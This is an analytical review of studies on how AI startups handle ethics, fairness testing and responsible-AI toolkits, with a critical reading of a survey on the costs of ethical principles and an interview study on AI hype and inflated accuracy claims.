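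Teams that tried to explain their models' results found it difficult. A publicly listed pet-care company used LIME, a method that estimates which inputs mattered most to a particular prediction, but its customers did not find the results helpful. A consulting startup used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, to win customers' trust. It had to design a separate display for each type of data, and customers still did not know how to read the numbers.

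Many interviewees settled for an easier method, which was to feed the model examples and look at the output. The shopping startup made these checks stricter after a model it had trained to attract clicks started recommending blurry pictures and strange content. Such checks are useful, but they find only the problems that somebody thinks to look for.

Five interviewees thought they could safely release a model that might be biased because a person could overrule it. The chief operating officer of a medical diagnostics startup considered explanations unnecessary because the product only supported a human diagnosis, and the Finnish developers had said something similar about theirs. The same executive called the risk of undetected failures low, since a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth reply that the patient might not agree. They also cite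 research showing that people tend to follow a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone. A startup saves money by relying on users to catch mistakes, so it has a strong incentive to overestimate how well they do it.

Eight interviewees said that data protection laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had not substantially changed their work. Some may have been right, because the GDPR has little bearing on a company with no presence or users in Europe. One publicly listed company had spent more than six months of engineering time on compliance. Its data engineer complained about requests to delete data but thought the work had been very good for the company, which now knew much better what data it held. An early-stage startup would struggle to spare that much engineering time.

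None of the 17 had considered whether a deletion request should affect models already trained on the data. Several set themselves stricter privacy rules than the law required, but often the same people also wanted to collect as much data as they could.

Hopkins and Booth attribute many of these problems to scarce resources, and the dog startup's case supports this explanation. The evidence on fairness testing supports it less well, because the two publicly listed companies had no effective method either. Hopkins and Booth relied on people's descriptions of their own work, usually from one person per company, and did not examine any of the models.

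### Tools that small firms had no time to use

For *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (2021), Crockett, Colyer and colleagues had collected 77 toolkits for responsible AI by July 2021, counting checklists, guidelines and workshop exercises as toolkits. They also asked British companies what stopped them from using these toolkits.

The consultation began with two roundtables in June and July 2020, with 20 and 18 participants, followed by interviews. The participants included members of parliament, regulators and the payments company Visa, as well as small businesses. In 2021, the researchers ran ethics workshops for two groups of businesses in the Greater Manchester AI Foundry, a publicly funded programme that helps firms develop AI products. They introduced several tools and collected the firms' reactions. They defined a small or medium-sized business as having fewer than 250 employees,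 so the sample probably included firms much older and larger than a typical startup.

The workshop participants thought the tools were useful. They particularly liked consequence scanning, in which a team meets early in a project to discuss what harm its product might do. But they said using any of the tools would depend on having people and time to spare. They found the guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, long and complicated, and said it lacked practical advice on how to apply it. One data scientist had not known that some of it existed. Participants asked for training or free consultancy, and for examples of companies that had benefited.

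The firms were less interested in consulting the public. They did not know how to do it, doubted that it would bring clear benefits and worried about giving away trade secrets. They were unconvinced that it was worth doing, rather than wanting to do it and being unable to.

Three experts in AI, ethics and business then scored the toolkits against 33 criteria. They found that 95% of the toolkits dealt at least moderately with fairness, but 83% had no training material and 69% had no example of anyone using them. For 90% of the toolkits, the experts found little or no evidence that a small business had adopted them. The highest-scoring toolkit, from Microsoft, had neither examples nor training guides.

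In one published example of adoption, Loomi, a startup that made an AI assistant, repositioned its product with ethics as a selling point. It did so using an ethics framework from Digital Catapult, a British innovation organisation. The product may have improved as a result, but repositioning alone is a change in marketing.

In *SMEs and Explainable AI*, Wright, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied small companies and startups in Australia. They likewise describe such firms as less likely than larger ones to have the time or resources to learn about ethical principles and how to apply them.

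Running a tool probably takes less time than fixing the problems it finds. A consequence-scanning session can take as little as 90 minutes. If all eight people at Sorrel attended, that would be 12 hours of work, which even a company with five months of cash could spare. After Sorrel's bias test, the founders learned that fixing the software would take eight weeks. A simpler toolkit would make problems easier to find, but the company would still have to pay for the fixes.

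The study is better evidence about the toolkits than about the businesses. Crockett and colleagues rarely say how many participants held a given view, and they asked for opinions on workshops they had run themselves, which may have made participants polite. They did not report whether anyone used the tools afterwards. They also acknowledge that small businesses may have used toolkits without anyone publishing an account.

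### What German startups call ethics

Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022), in *German AI Start-Ups and “AI Ethics”*, let their interviewees define ethics. By December 2021 they had completed 64 interviews, 60 in German. Founders and co-founders made up 64% of the interviewees and employees 30%. The rest came from startup associations or accelerators. They conducted the interviews by video because the pandemic prevented them from observing people at work. To get beyond abstract answers, they asked each person to picture the company and put an imaginary sticky note reading "ethics" wherever ethics played a role.

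One founder's company used computer vision, software that interprets images, to improve industrial production. Employees wanted a say in which clients the company took on and, above all, the ability to refuse military work. Management set up an ethics council of an employee, a doctoral candidate and a student, which surveyed the staff about what mattered to them. The answers went into an "ethics matrix", a spreadsheet in which employees scored each new client or project, with higher scores for more troubling ones. The company considered a client acceptable if its average score was below a threshold. The council discussed clients just above the threshold and senior managers rejected the extreme cases, but the founders still effectively made every decision.

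Sloane and Zakrzewski divide ethical practices like this one into five parts, all of which appear in the founder's story:

- A principle is an idea that guides how people in the company act together. Here it was *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination, which means that employees take part in the company's decisions.
- A need is a business problem that the principle helps to solve. The founder could not pay high salaries and had to attract talented young people in other ways, such as free beer after work and a real say in decisions.
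- A narrative is the story that justifies the practice. In this case, it was that a company stays ethical if its employees help to choose its clients and so work out a shared set of values.
- A materialisation is the concrete form that the principle takes, such as an object, a process or a job. The spreadsheet was one, and so was the council.
- A cultural genealogy is the history behind the principle. A German law of 1920 gave workers elected councils to represent them. The Nazis broke up the institutions of co-determination, and West Germany restored them after the war. Few startup employees belong to unions, but the idea that staff should have a say has survived.

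The researchers found ten principles in all, and the other one they discuss in detail is *Verantwortung*, or responsibility. At one startup, employees who cooked together in the company kitchen talked about whether automatic doors might injure someone if their sensors failed, then used an internal newsletter to share their points with everyone else. Another startup let volunteers write an ethics strategy during working hours. Responsibility also met business needs, since founders wanted to look reliable to clients who did not understand AI.

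Sloane and Zakrzewski conclude that these companies did not practise ethics out of altruism. The ethics were not necessarily fake, since the employees who objected to military clients apparently meant it, and the founder listened at least partly because they were hard to replace. Scholars who study corporate ethics offices expect this kind of pressure to give such offices power. It matters more whether the matrix ever led the company to turn down a client it wanted, but the paper does not report how many clients the managers rejected or what those clients were worth. Almost every interviewee described refusing military work as ethics, but a startup loses no business by refusing if no army has approached it.

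Sloane and Zakrzewski's list of materialisations for the two principles includes advisory boards, staff votes, mission statements, compliance officers, donations to local causes and time off for climate strikes. None of them tests whether a model treats people fairly, though such tests may belong under one of the eight principles that the paper leaves out. Still, a founder could sincerely tell an interviewer that ethics mattered a great deal at the company and mean that the staff had voted on clients and taken Fridays off for climate strikes, not that the model treated people like Sorrel's rejected applicants fairly.

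The sample probably makes German startups look more concerned with ethics than they were. Sloane and Zakrzewski acknowledge that the people who volunteered may already have been interested in the subject, and that the study reached more founders than employees. They also wrote the narratives by combining statements from several interviews, so a narrative may not match any one person's account.

### Comparing the four studies

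A founder who says nothing about ethics may not have thought about it, may have thought about it and done nothing, or may have acted on it without calling it ethics. The four studies contain examples of each.

Of the teams interviewed, the Finnish ones had most clearly not thought about how their work affected users. The better-informed people whom Hopkins and Booth interviewed worried about bias, but it had not occurred to any of them that deleting someone's data might affect a trained model.

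The dog startup, the shopping startup and the Manchester businesses had thought about a problem, or at least seen the value of a tool, but had not acted. Most of them said they lacked the resources. This is easy to believe of a junior developer whose manager has given the team no time for transparency, but it needs more checking when the speaker is a founder, who decides how the company uses its time and money. The shopping startup could have paid to include more brands but chose to spend the money elsewhere, which may have been the right decision. None of the interviewers saw the accounts, so they could not tell a company that had no choice from one that had other priorities.

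Some teams took steps that could count as ethical practice but didn't describe them that way. The Finnish developers did this with their documentation. The pet-care company in Hopkins and Booth's study tested its models with vets in something like a clinical trial, partly because it wanted to know what else might change when a practice began using them. The chief technology officer of a real-estate startup decided that people should always make its property valuations, because human judgement seemed irreplaceable and automation might not be profitable. The consulting startup avoided clients who understood too little about data, in order to save time. The last two decisions probably protected some people from bad software, though neither company made them for that reason. They therefore don't count as costly actions, which require giving something up for an ethical reason, but a researcher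 who looked only at products would count them.

Many of the German startups used the word "ethics" for things that other companies would call recruitment, legal compliance or staff relations, while Kate, an ethics worker, avoided the word. Counting mentions of ethics could therefore make those startups look more active than they were, and would miss some of Kate's work.

The studies' findings differ on how much thought small teams gave to ethics, but much of the difference may come from whom the researchers asked and how. Vakkuri and colleagues found very little such thought when they spoke mainly to junior staff on projects where nobody had formally considered ethics, while Sloane and Zakrzewski found a lot among interviewees who were mainly founders who had agreed to talk about ethics. The country, the industry or the three years between the two papers could also explain the difference.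 Interviewing a founder and a junior developer at the same company would help separate these explanations, but none of the four studies did so systematically.

These findings also reflect the period when the interviews took place. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practice across the industry in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, and report that awareness has grown since, though training and organisational support still lag behind. A question about harm would be less likely to surprise a developer today. But the dog startup's team already knew that its data should be more diverse, so greater awareness would not have solved its problem.

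## A survey of what principles had cost startups, 2021 to 2024

In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) tried to count how often startups make sacrifices for their principles. They asked AI startups whether they had ethical principles, and then whether they had ever turned down business, dismissed someone or given up data because of them.

### What the researchers asked

The researchers wrote to 3,790 AI startups around the world and received 225 replies between January and March 2021, a response rate of 6%. They found most of the companies on Crunchbase, a database of startups, by searching for AI companies that had raised money, were still operating and had not gone public. The survey went to founders, chief technology officers and other executives who would know both the business and the technology.

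The main results cover 160 startups. Bessen and colleagues dropped companies that were more than ten years old, had gone public or had bought another company. On average, the 160 startups were nearly four years old and had 36 employees, though about a third had ten or fewer.

One question was "Does your firm have a set of ethical AI principles?" It did not define such principles, so a founder could have said yes because of a page on the website, a privacy policy or an understanding between two co-founders. The next question was whether startups with principles had ever turned down business that conflicted with them, dismissed an employee who did not follow them, or stopped using training data that did not fit them. Respondents could answer yes, no, or "I don't know or N/A" for each.

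All three actions can be costly, but the survey had no question about how much they cost, so a startup that declined a $500 pilot project counts the same as one that gave up half its revenue.

Another question covered steps that a startup might take whether or not it had principles. Of the 160 startups, 69% had hired a female programmer or one from an under-represented minority, 46% had considered gender or racial diversity when choosing training data, 35% had sought expert advice on ethics and 27% had offered training on unconscious bias. Some of these steps are easy. A company of 36 people could report the first after hiring one female programmer. No question covered whether the startup had tested its model for bias, which is what the retailer wanted to know about Sorrel.

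### What the principles had cost

Of the 160 startups, 93 (58%) said they had principles. The last column below is the number of startups that took each costly action, divided by 93.

| Because of its principles, the startup had | Startups | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
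| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 7% | 11% |

(Ten out of 160 is closer to 6%, but the paper gives 7%.)

These numbers add up to 80, but some startups are counted more than once. Bessen and colleagues say only that more than half of the startups with principles had taken at least one costly action, but they also report how strongly the answers correlated, which is enough to estimate the overlaps. About 20 startups had both turned down business and dropped data. Of the ten that had dismissed someone, about nine had also turned down business. By this estimate, roughly 50 startups had taken at least one costly action and 43, or 46%, had taken none.

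The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives a lower figure, 40%, for startups that had never acted on their principles at a cost. It was summarising a later, larger version of the study, which approached 4,593 startups. The figure does not appear in the 2022 working paper or in the abstract of the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022). The firm does not make clear whether the 40% is a share of startups with principles or of all respondents. If it is a share of all respondents, about 69% of startups with principles had never acted on them at a cost, which would be hard to reconcile with the earlier counts.

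A minority of startups reported most of the costly actions. This could mean that some founders take their principles much more seriously than others, or that some respondents tend to tick "yes".

Only startups with written principles could report a costly action in the survey, and the analysis counts all the others as having taken none. If the chief technology officer of a startup without written principles had refused to sell software to a police force, the data would not include that refusal. The survey therefore cannot show whether startups with written principles turn away more customers than startups without them.

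### Why a startup might never have paid

Sorrel's founders would have answered that they had principles and had never taken any of the three actions. In their case, the answers would correctly suggest a gap between principles and practice, because they broke their own rule to win a customer. But a startup that had never faced such a choice would have given the same answers.

Many young companies may never have faced a customer, dataset or employee that conflicted with their principles. Suppose that every startup, however principled, has a one-in-five chance of facing such a conflict each year. After four years, about 41% would never have faced one (0.8⁴ = 0.41). The one-in-five chance is invented, but the example shows that a figure like 40% or 46% could arise even if every startup were sincere. Bessen and colleagues point out that very small companies also have almost nobody to dismiss.

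Principles can also affect what a startup does without producing a refusal that can be counted. If a startup's sales staff know that it won't do military work, they may never bring a military customer to the founders. The list also leaves out other costs. If Sorrel's founders had delayed the launch for eight weeks to fix their software, they would have spent about $330,000 of their remaining $940,000, and could still truthfully have answered no to all three questions.

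Errors in the other direction are just as likely. The paper concedes that some of these outcomes might have happened anyway, or that respondents might have wrongly credited them to the principles. A founder might drop a dataset because it is messy and later remember the decision as an ethical one, or turn away a disagreeable customer who was unlikely to pay anyway.

### The 94% who did not reply

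*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) repeats the 58% figure with a caution about the survey's method. The caution is justified. If startups with principles were twice as likely to reply as those without, the true share with principles would be about 41%.

The bias may have been smaller than that. The survey also asked about data, customers and technology, and the ethics questions were numbered 50 to 52, so they probably came late. Most people who ignored the invitation were probably not avoiding the subject of ethics. Sloane and Zakrzewski, by contrast, had invited German founders specifically to talk about ethics.

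Bessen and colleagues tried to correct for non-response with a two-step method named after the economist James Heckman. First, they used a list of nearly 5,000 AI startups to estimate how likely each one was to reply, given its age and location. They then turned that estimate into a number called the inverse Mills ratio and added it to their main model:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here z is the startup's score from the first step, Φ(z) is its estimated probability of replying, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that score. A startup with a 6% chance of replying has a ratio of about 2.0, and a startup with a 50% chance has a ratio of about 0.8. If startups with high ratios have principles more or less often than others, reluctance to reply is probably related to ethics, and the model adjusts for it.

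The adjustment made almost no difference to the main results, but this is only mildly reassuring. The method works best with a factor that affects whether a startup replies but is not otherwise related to its ethics. Age does not meet the second condition, since the paper's own figures imply that about 51% of startups under three years old had principles, compared with 71% of older ones. The paper is also inconsistent about age. Younger startups are described in the text as less likely to reply, but the estimates show them as more likely. Being based in California, where startups replied much less often, may be a better guide, but it reveals little about how a founder feels about ethics surveys.

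The researchers also used coarsened exact matching. They sorted startups by whether they had a US headquarters, whether they were less than three years old and whether they had fewer than 11 employees. They then weighted the startups so that those with and without principles had the same mix of traits. Before the weighting, 75% of startups without principles were less than three years old, compared with 56% of those with principles. Afterwards, the figure was 56% for both.

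Matching is a sensible technique, but the researchers applied it to the wrong groups. To learn whether working with a technology company makes a startup more likely to adopt principles, they should have matched startups that have such a partner with similar startups that don't. Instead, they matched startups by whether they have principles, which is the result they wanted to explain. Startups with and without a partner could therefore still differ in age and size. The estimates were nearly the same with or without matching, so it did little harm but also gives little extra reason to trust them.

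### Data partners and privacy law

The clearest pattern in the survey was that startups that worked with other technology companies to get data were more likely to have principles. About 45% of startups had such a partnership. The difference was 23 percentage points (the +0.23 in the paper's results), which works out at roughly 71% of startups with a data partner and 48% of those without. With only 160 startups, the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 39 points.

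Startups with data partners were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles, 15 points more likely to have dropped training data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. Part of these differences comes from the survey's design, since only startups with principles could report these actions. About 40% of startups with principles had turned down business, so a 23-point gap in having principles would by itself produce a gap of about nine points in turning down business. The remaining 14 points suggest that, among startups with principles, those with data partners were also more likely to have acted on them.

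Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology companies set ethical norms that startups follow. A company that shares data with a startup could be blamed if the startup misuses the data, so it has good reason to ask about the startup's principles first. Large companies may also teach responsible AI through their programmes for startups.

However, the survey question was whether the startup worked with "other technology firms" to access data, and those firms could include other startups. In a later version of the survey, 48% of startups had a data-sharing relationship, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The evidence that the largest companies are responsible for the pattern is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

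The influence may also run the other way, with principles helping a startup win a data partner, and the researchers say they cannot rule this out. Or a third factor may explain both. For example, a startup that sells to hospitals might need both outside data and written principles to satisfy its customers. A simpler explanation for the dropped data may be that a startup with a second source can discard some and still have a product, which may not be true of a startup with only one dataset. But that wouldn't explain why startups with data partners also turned down more business.

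Startups that had created a compliance job, moved resources to compliance or deleted data because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, were also more likely to have principles, by 24 percentage points. In the sample, 63% had done at least one of these things, and the effect did not differ significantly between American and European startups. The link is plausible, because a startup that has had to work out what data it holds is better placed to write principles about data. A listed company in Hopkins and Booth's study had found that complying with the GDPR taught it what data it held. Some respondents may also have counted their GDPR policy as their ethical principles.

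Startups with GDPR experience were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data because of their principles. But deleting data to comply with the GDPR was one way to qualify as having GDPR experience, so the same deletion could count as both. For example, a startup that deleted customer records in 2018 to obey the law might have described the deletion as a matter of principle. The links between GDPR experience and the other two sacrifices, which don't have this problem, were small and could easily be due to chance.

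Needing data may make a startup less likely to have principles. Startups without principles were more likely than those with them to say that data was the most important resource in their market. Of 58 such startups, 45 (78%) used neural networks, a type of AI that usually needs a lot of training data. However, most startups that used neural networks had principles.

All these patterns leave most of the variation between startups unexplained. The model with data partners accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether startups have principles, and so does the model with GDPR experience.

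### Contradictory figures

According to the working paper's abstract, startups with funding from institutional investors beyond the seed stage were more likely to have principles, but the main results show they were about 25 points less likely.

The abstract's claim seems to come from a separate model that looked at two kinds of funding together: any money raised by the end of 2019, and money from institutional investors at Series A or later. The model includes an interaction, an extra term for startups that had both. It compares each group with startups that had neither:

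- earlier funding only: −0.470, or 47 points less likely to have principles
- institutional funding only: −0.062, or 6 points less likely
- both: −0.470 − 0.062 + 0.366 = −0.166, or 17 points less likely

The interaction of +0.366 makes the combined effect less negative, but not positive. Startups with both kinds of funding had principles more often than those with earlier funding alone, but less often than those with neither.

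Even the negative result is unreliable. The text gives the share of startups with institutional funding as 24%, but the accompanying table gives 11%, about 18 companies, and lists 24% for seed funding. The paper's definitions also don't fit its model. Under those definitions, every startup with institutional funding should also count as having earlier funding, so the second group should be empty. The abstract of the published version drops the claim about investors. The survey is not good evidence that later-stage investors encourage startups to adopt principles or discourage them from doing so.

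The figures for sacrifices startups made for their principles also conflict. *Ethics and AI Startups*, posted on Boston University's website in August 2021 by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, reported that among startups with principles, 9% had turned down business, 30% had dismissed an employee and 28% had dropped data. A dismissal rate of 30% would mean about 28 startups, but the main table shows only ten.

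Most likely, somebody swapped two labels. A chart in the working paper shows the same three percentages, apparently for startups with more than ten employees, and also gives 30% for dismissals and 9% for turning down business. Switching those two would make dismissals the rarest action and turning down business the most common, as in the main table. It would also fit the paper's regional chart, where 34% of European startups had turned down business and 5% had dismissed someone. The mistake in the post makes AI startups look three times as willing to fire an employee over ethics as to turn down business.

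The 58% figure doesn't fit the paper's breakdown by company size. According to the paper, 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, as did 60% of smaller ones, so the overall share should be at least 60%. The appendix mentions 58 startups without principles. Together with the 93 that had them, that makes 151 startups, 62% of them with principles. The other nine of the 160 may not have known or may not have answered. Either way, a majority of the startups that replied said they had principles.

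### Principles, actions and later funding

The survey grew after 2021. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a set of slides for a talk in May 2024, reports 376 replies from 4,593 startups, a response rate of 8%. The share with principles was 59%, almost the same as before. This is not good evidence that nothing changed between 2021 and 2024, because the slides do not say when the additional replies were collected.

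Startups with principles did not go on to raise more venture capital than those without, but startups that had taken what Impink calls "pro-ethics actions", including dropping data, turning down business and hiring minority programmers, did. According to Gilbert + Tobin, one such action made little difference, while taking three or more was associated with significantly more funding, and the link seemed stronger for startups using complex systems such as neural networks.

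The researchers' explanation is that investors can't learn much from principles because they are too easy to copy, while an expensive action is harder to fake. Investors can see some actions more easily than others. They can look up a startup's programmers on LinkedIn, but they probably wouldn't know about a customer it had turned away unless a founder told them.

The category is also broader than "costly action" suggests. The index that Gilbert + Tobin describe includes hiring diverse programmers, training staff about unconscious bias, seeking expert advice and looking for more representative data. Almost 80% of the startups had done at least one of these. A good programmer who is a woman costs no more to hire than one who is a man, and better data may make a better product. Investors who don't care about ethics could still reward these startups for being well run.

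Startups might also have raised the money before they took the ethical actions. Sorrel's founders had five months of cash when their software failed its test. With two years of cash, they might have waited eight weeks and hired an expert on age discrimination, and a researcher would then have found a well-funded startup taking ethical action. A growing startup has usually raised more money, and it also hires more people, so it is more likely to have hired at least one woman as a programmer. Startups reported whether they had "ever" taken each action but not when, so the survey results don't show whether the actions came before or after the funding rounds.

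The 2021 results give only weak support to the idea that startups raise money first and make sacrifices for their principles later. Startups that had raised money by the end of 2019 were about 12 points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles, but this difference could fairly easily be due to chance. They were no more likely to have dropped data or dismissed anyone for that reason. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

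*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) examines public benefit corporations, companies whose legal form lets them pursue a social aim alongside profit. These companies raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. Venture capital firms invested more in them after raising funds with a social purpose, and less after American states adopted policies against investing on environmental or social grounds. Both changes affected investors' preferences without changing the startups, so this is fairly good evidence that some investors' own values affect where they invest. It does not show that the same investors can recognise a careful AI startup, because the way a company tests its software, unlike its legal form, is not on public record.

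The larger version of the AI survey does not appear to have been published in a journal. Seamans's curriculum vitae, *Robert Seamans* (February 2026), lists the 2022 conference paper. In *Rethinking AI Ethics Beyond Compliance* (HEC Paris, 2025), Impink, who now teaches at HEC Paris, said that many startups had ethical policies and acted on them without being legally required to. He added that the policies might still lack oversight boards, or audits to encourage employees to follow them.

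## What founders told investors and what they did in-house, 2022

Bessen and colleagues counted sacrifices in their survey, but they could not learn from it what founders say in a pitch and then do with the model in-house. Winecoff and Watkins asked about both when they interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American startups. They were studying the idea of "AI" more than ethics, and wanted to know how investors, clients and regulators affect the way entrepreneurs define, discuss and build AI, and when entrepreneurs go along with that pressure or resist it.

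### The interviews

Fifteen of the 23 participants were founders or co-founders. Of all 23, seven worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness, with the rest in fields such as aviation and agriculture. Seven had answered a message from researchers they didn't know. The researchers recruited the others through chat groups, networking events, a university message board and personal contacts. Each participant received a $25 gift certificate.

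The interviewer first asked what the company did, how the interviewee defined AI, who funded the company and what the funders thought about AI. The interviewer asked about ethics last, including whether the team had ever discussed the social implications of its product. Because most of the conversation was about business, these interviewees probably had less reason to prepare answers about ethics than Sloane and Zakrzewski's German founders.

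Both researchers first read 11 of the transcripts and labelled passages with the interviewees' own words, such as "rocket fuel" for venture capital. They grouped the labels and chose five themes: AI hype, scientific legitimacy, the pressure to find money or clients, regulation, and personal values. They then sorted all 23 transcripts by theme, settling differences by discussion. Once crowdfunding and medical regulation came up, they looked for more companies with experience of them, so the sample can't show how common either is among startups.

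### Five responses to outside pressure

Winecoff and Watkins interpreted the answers using the management scholar Christine Oliver's 1991 list of five ways an organisation can respond to outsiders' expectations, from the most obedient to the most resistant. They applied only two of these, avoidance and defiance, directly to what they heard, but other parts of the interviews fit acquiescence and compromise.

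- **Acquiescence** is doing what outsiders expect. One company built health-privacy rules into its product because its customers had to follow them and could not otherwise buy it.
- **Compromise** is balancing demands that conflict. One entrepreneur in medical AI told investors about ambitious long-term goals but spoke more cautiously to physicians, who feared that algorithms would replace them.
- **Avoidance** is appearing to comply, or getting out of the way of the demand. Many interviewees called their products "AI" for investors while privately disliking the term. Another company stayed in markets with looser privacy laws, though its founder knew this could not last.
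- **Defiance** is refusing openly. One startup filled its website with scientific references, although most marketers thought they wouldn't sell the product.
- **Manipulation** is trying to change or control the people making the demand. The interviews contain no clear example, perhaps because small companies rarely have that much influence. One entrepreneur wanted the public to understand privacy technology better, but put the cost of educating a market at about $200 million.

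Oliver expected organisations to comply when they had something to gain, and to resist when demands conflicted or the law forced them. Da Silva and Rossoni (2024) argue in *How Professional and Market Logics and the Conflict between Institutional Demands Affect* that her list of five responses fits voluntary standards less well. They studied four Brazilian hospitals that had chosen to seek a quality certificate, and reduced the list to three responses: conforming, not conforming, and customising, which means meeting some requirements and adapting others to suit the hospital. AI ethics principles are usually voluntary too, so "customising" may describe many startups better than "defiance".

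Oliver calls one form of avoidance window dressing. *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* describes health organisations that set up committees and write job descriptions to suggest that they have adopted a new practice, while their staff carry on as before. The startups also put on a display, but many of them used it to hide their caution.

### Hype outside, checks inside

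The interviewees widely believed that investors reward companies for calling themselves AI companies. One said that five years earlier an AI startup could raise money without any proof. Another attributed investors' behaviour to fear of missing out, saying that junior staff at a fund worry about turning down the next Lyft and having their boss ask in five years why they passed up a billion dollars. But few interviewees could name a specific benefit the label had brought them. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of founders' beliefs about investors than of investors' behaviour.

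Interviewees also said that most investors and clients could not judge the technology or had no interest in it. Two had presented the scientific merits of their products, and investors dismissed the products as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another, who came from academia, had a slide full of numbers on the algorithm's performance and the return on investment. Academic friends wanted more numbers, while the heads of other startups advised dropping the slide. The pitch without numbers worked fine with technology investors.

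The entrepreneurs used the language that seemed to work. One hated having "AI" in the company's name but kept it to benefit from the hype. At another company, staff almost always said "machine learning" among themselves.

Several founders described strict in-house practices. Scientists selected the data and checked its quality, and engineers tested models on data from places absent from the training data. One company let academic partners run its algorithm, analyse the results and decide how to write them up. This example is the most convincing because people outside the company controlled the evaluation.

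Winecoff and Watkins call this split "decoupling." It is the reverse of the usual accusation, since the work was better than the message. But the engineers' careful testing of the real product doesn't excuse an inflated claim, because an investor who buys shares based on that claim has still paid for something that does not exist.

Scientific care also differs from ethics. Three interviewees said their companies had designed algorithms to work equally well across demographic groups. Others knew that AI could reproduce racial bias but thought race was irrelevant to their models, or that bias was a priority only in fields such as healthcare and finance. Four hoped to build their values into their products eventually but had made little progress. One entrepreneur often discussed ethics at their main job but never at their startup. Another said they did not believe in ethics and built whatever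 was possible.

Winecoff and Watkins think that appealing to the founders' scientific pride could interest them in ethics, because a model that fails for some groups is also a worse model. This argument could persuade an engineer to test on more kinds of people, but it doesn't address models that work well and cause harm. One entrepreneur they interviewed had thought about that problem and refused to do business in China because the product would be useful for surveillance there, though the entrepreneur admitted that the technology would get out eventually.

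Some of the exaggeration seems to have started inside the companies. Several interviewees treated deep learning, which uses large neural networks, as the only real AI, and one called it "magic". Most of those who used it had adapted a model that researchers elsewhere had already trained, a shortcut called transfer learning. One had used about a hundred labelled images to build a classifier that was more than 90% accurate. A chief technology officer had decided, before his company had collected any data, that only deep learning would be accurate enough. Winecoff and Watkins doubt that this talk was for investors, who would hardly be able to tell deep learning from other methods. They suspect that founders wanted to impress other startups or reassure themselves.

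*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues more generally that AI hype often begins with researchers and developers, then spreads through the media, funders and the public. One of the 23 would probably have agreed, having left a research culture that celebrated tiny accuracy gains nobody could reproduce. Some of the exaggeration therefore starts with scientists themselves, not with pressure from investors.

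### Getting above 90%

Several entrepreneurs said that outsiders had a fixed number in mind for good accuracy, usually 90%. One compared this to shops pricing items at $9.99. Another said that if a model fell short of 90% when a correct answer anywhere in its top three guesses counted, the company could count the top five instead, because people see a 9 and don't ask what the number measures.

In an invented example, a startup makes an app that uses a photograph of a leaf to rank 20 possible crop diseases from most to least likely. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the app ranks the right disease first 710 times, second 100, third 60, fourth 30 and fifth 20.

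| Guesses that count | Photographs counted as correct | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 710 | 71% | 5% |
| First three | 870 | 87% | 15% |
| First five | 920 | 92% | 25% |

All three scores are correct and come from the same model. Counting more guesses can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Counting five guesses may be fair if the app gives a plant scientist a shortlist to check in a laboratory. A farmer who sprays for the first disease listed needs the 71% figure, because he will use the wrong treatment 290 times in 1,000. The startup misleads him if it advertises "92% accurate" without explaining the number.

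A careful test can also make a good product look worse than a rival's. Suppose two hypothetical startups, Alder and Birch, make software that detects irregular heartbeats. Alder tests its software on 500 recordings from a large hospital and 500 from small clinics with older equipment. The software gets 94% of the hospital recordings and 86% of the clinic recordings right, for an overall score of 90%. Birch tests only on hospital recordings and scores 96%. Its software would get 74% right at the small clinics, but Birch has never tested it there.

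In a pitch, Birch beats Alder by 96% to 90%. A small clinic that chose Birch on that basis would get 260 wrong results per 1,000 recordings, when Alder would have given it 140. On Alder's mix of recordings, Birch would score 85%. (The hospital, though, would be right to prefer Birch.)

One of the entrepreneurs was in the same position as Alder. He had used varied data so that his algorithm would work in new places, which made his figures look worse than those of competitors who used more uniform data. Hopkins and Booth had noticed the same incentive to use uniform data.

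Investors can avoid the problem by testing competing products on the same data. One interviewee's investors independently checked the company's algorithm, which let the company show what its product could do without competing on marketing. A fund that compares only the numbers in pitch decks will tend to favour the Birches.

Winecoff and Watkins worry that the same thing could happen to measures of fairness. They single out the 80% rule, which Sorrel used and which researchers have often used without its legal context. If investors began asking for "80% or above" as they ask for 90% accuracy, Sorrel's founders could run their test on batch after batch of applications until the software passed.

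### Turning down investors and clients

Several interviewees avoided venture capital or were wary of it. One had become wary at an earlier startup, where the investors wanted publicity so that the company could raise its next round at a higher price, although the business needed slow growth.

This entrepreneur described how the pressure builds. Investors can judge a startup without revenue only by its promise, but once it has revenue, they can ask why sales aren't growing faster, so the founder has a reason to put off revenue and keep the hype going. Meanwhile, the investors encourage more spending, which shortens the runway and makes the next round more urgent. The founder also has to satisfy both customers, who care what the product does today, and investors, who care what it will do in five years, even as those demands diverge. This is one person's account, but it explains how a founder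 could come to exaggerate without planning to.

AI can make the mismatch worse. Labelling data is expensive, and a model needs monitoring after release, so a fund that values an AI company like an ordinary software company may set deadlines that leave too little time for sound testing. However, one entrepreneur thought the company would never have built its machine learning without venture capital.

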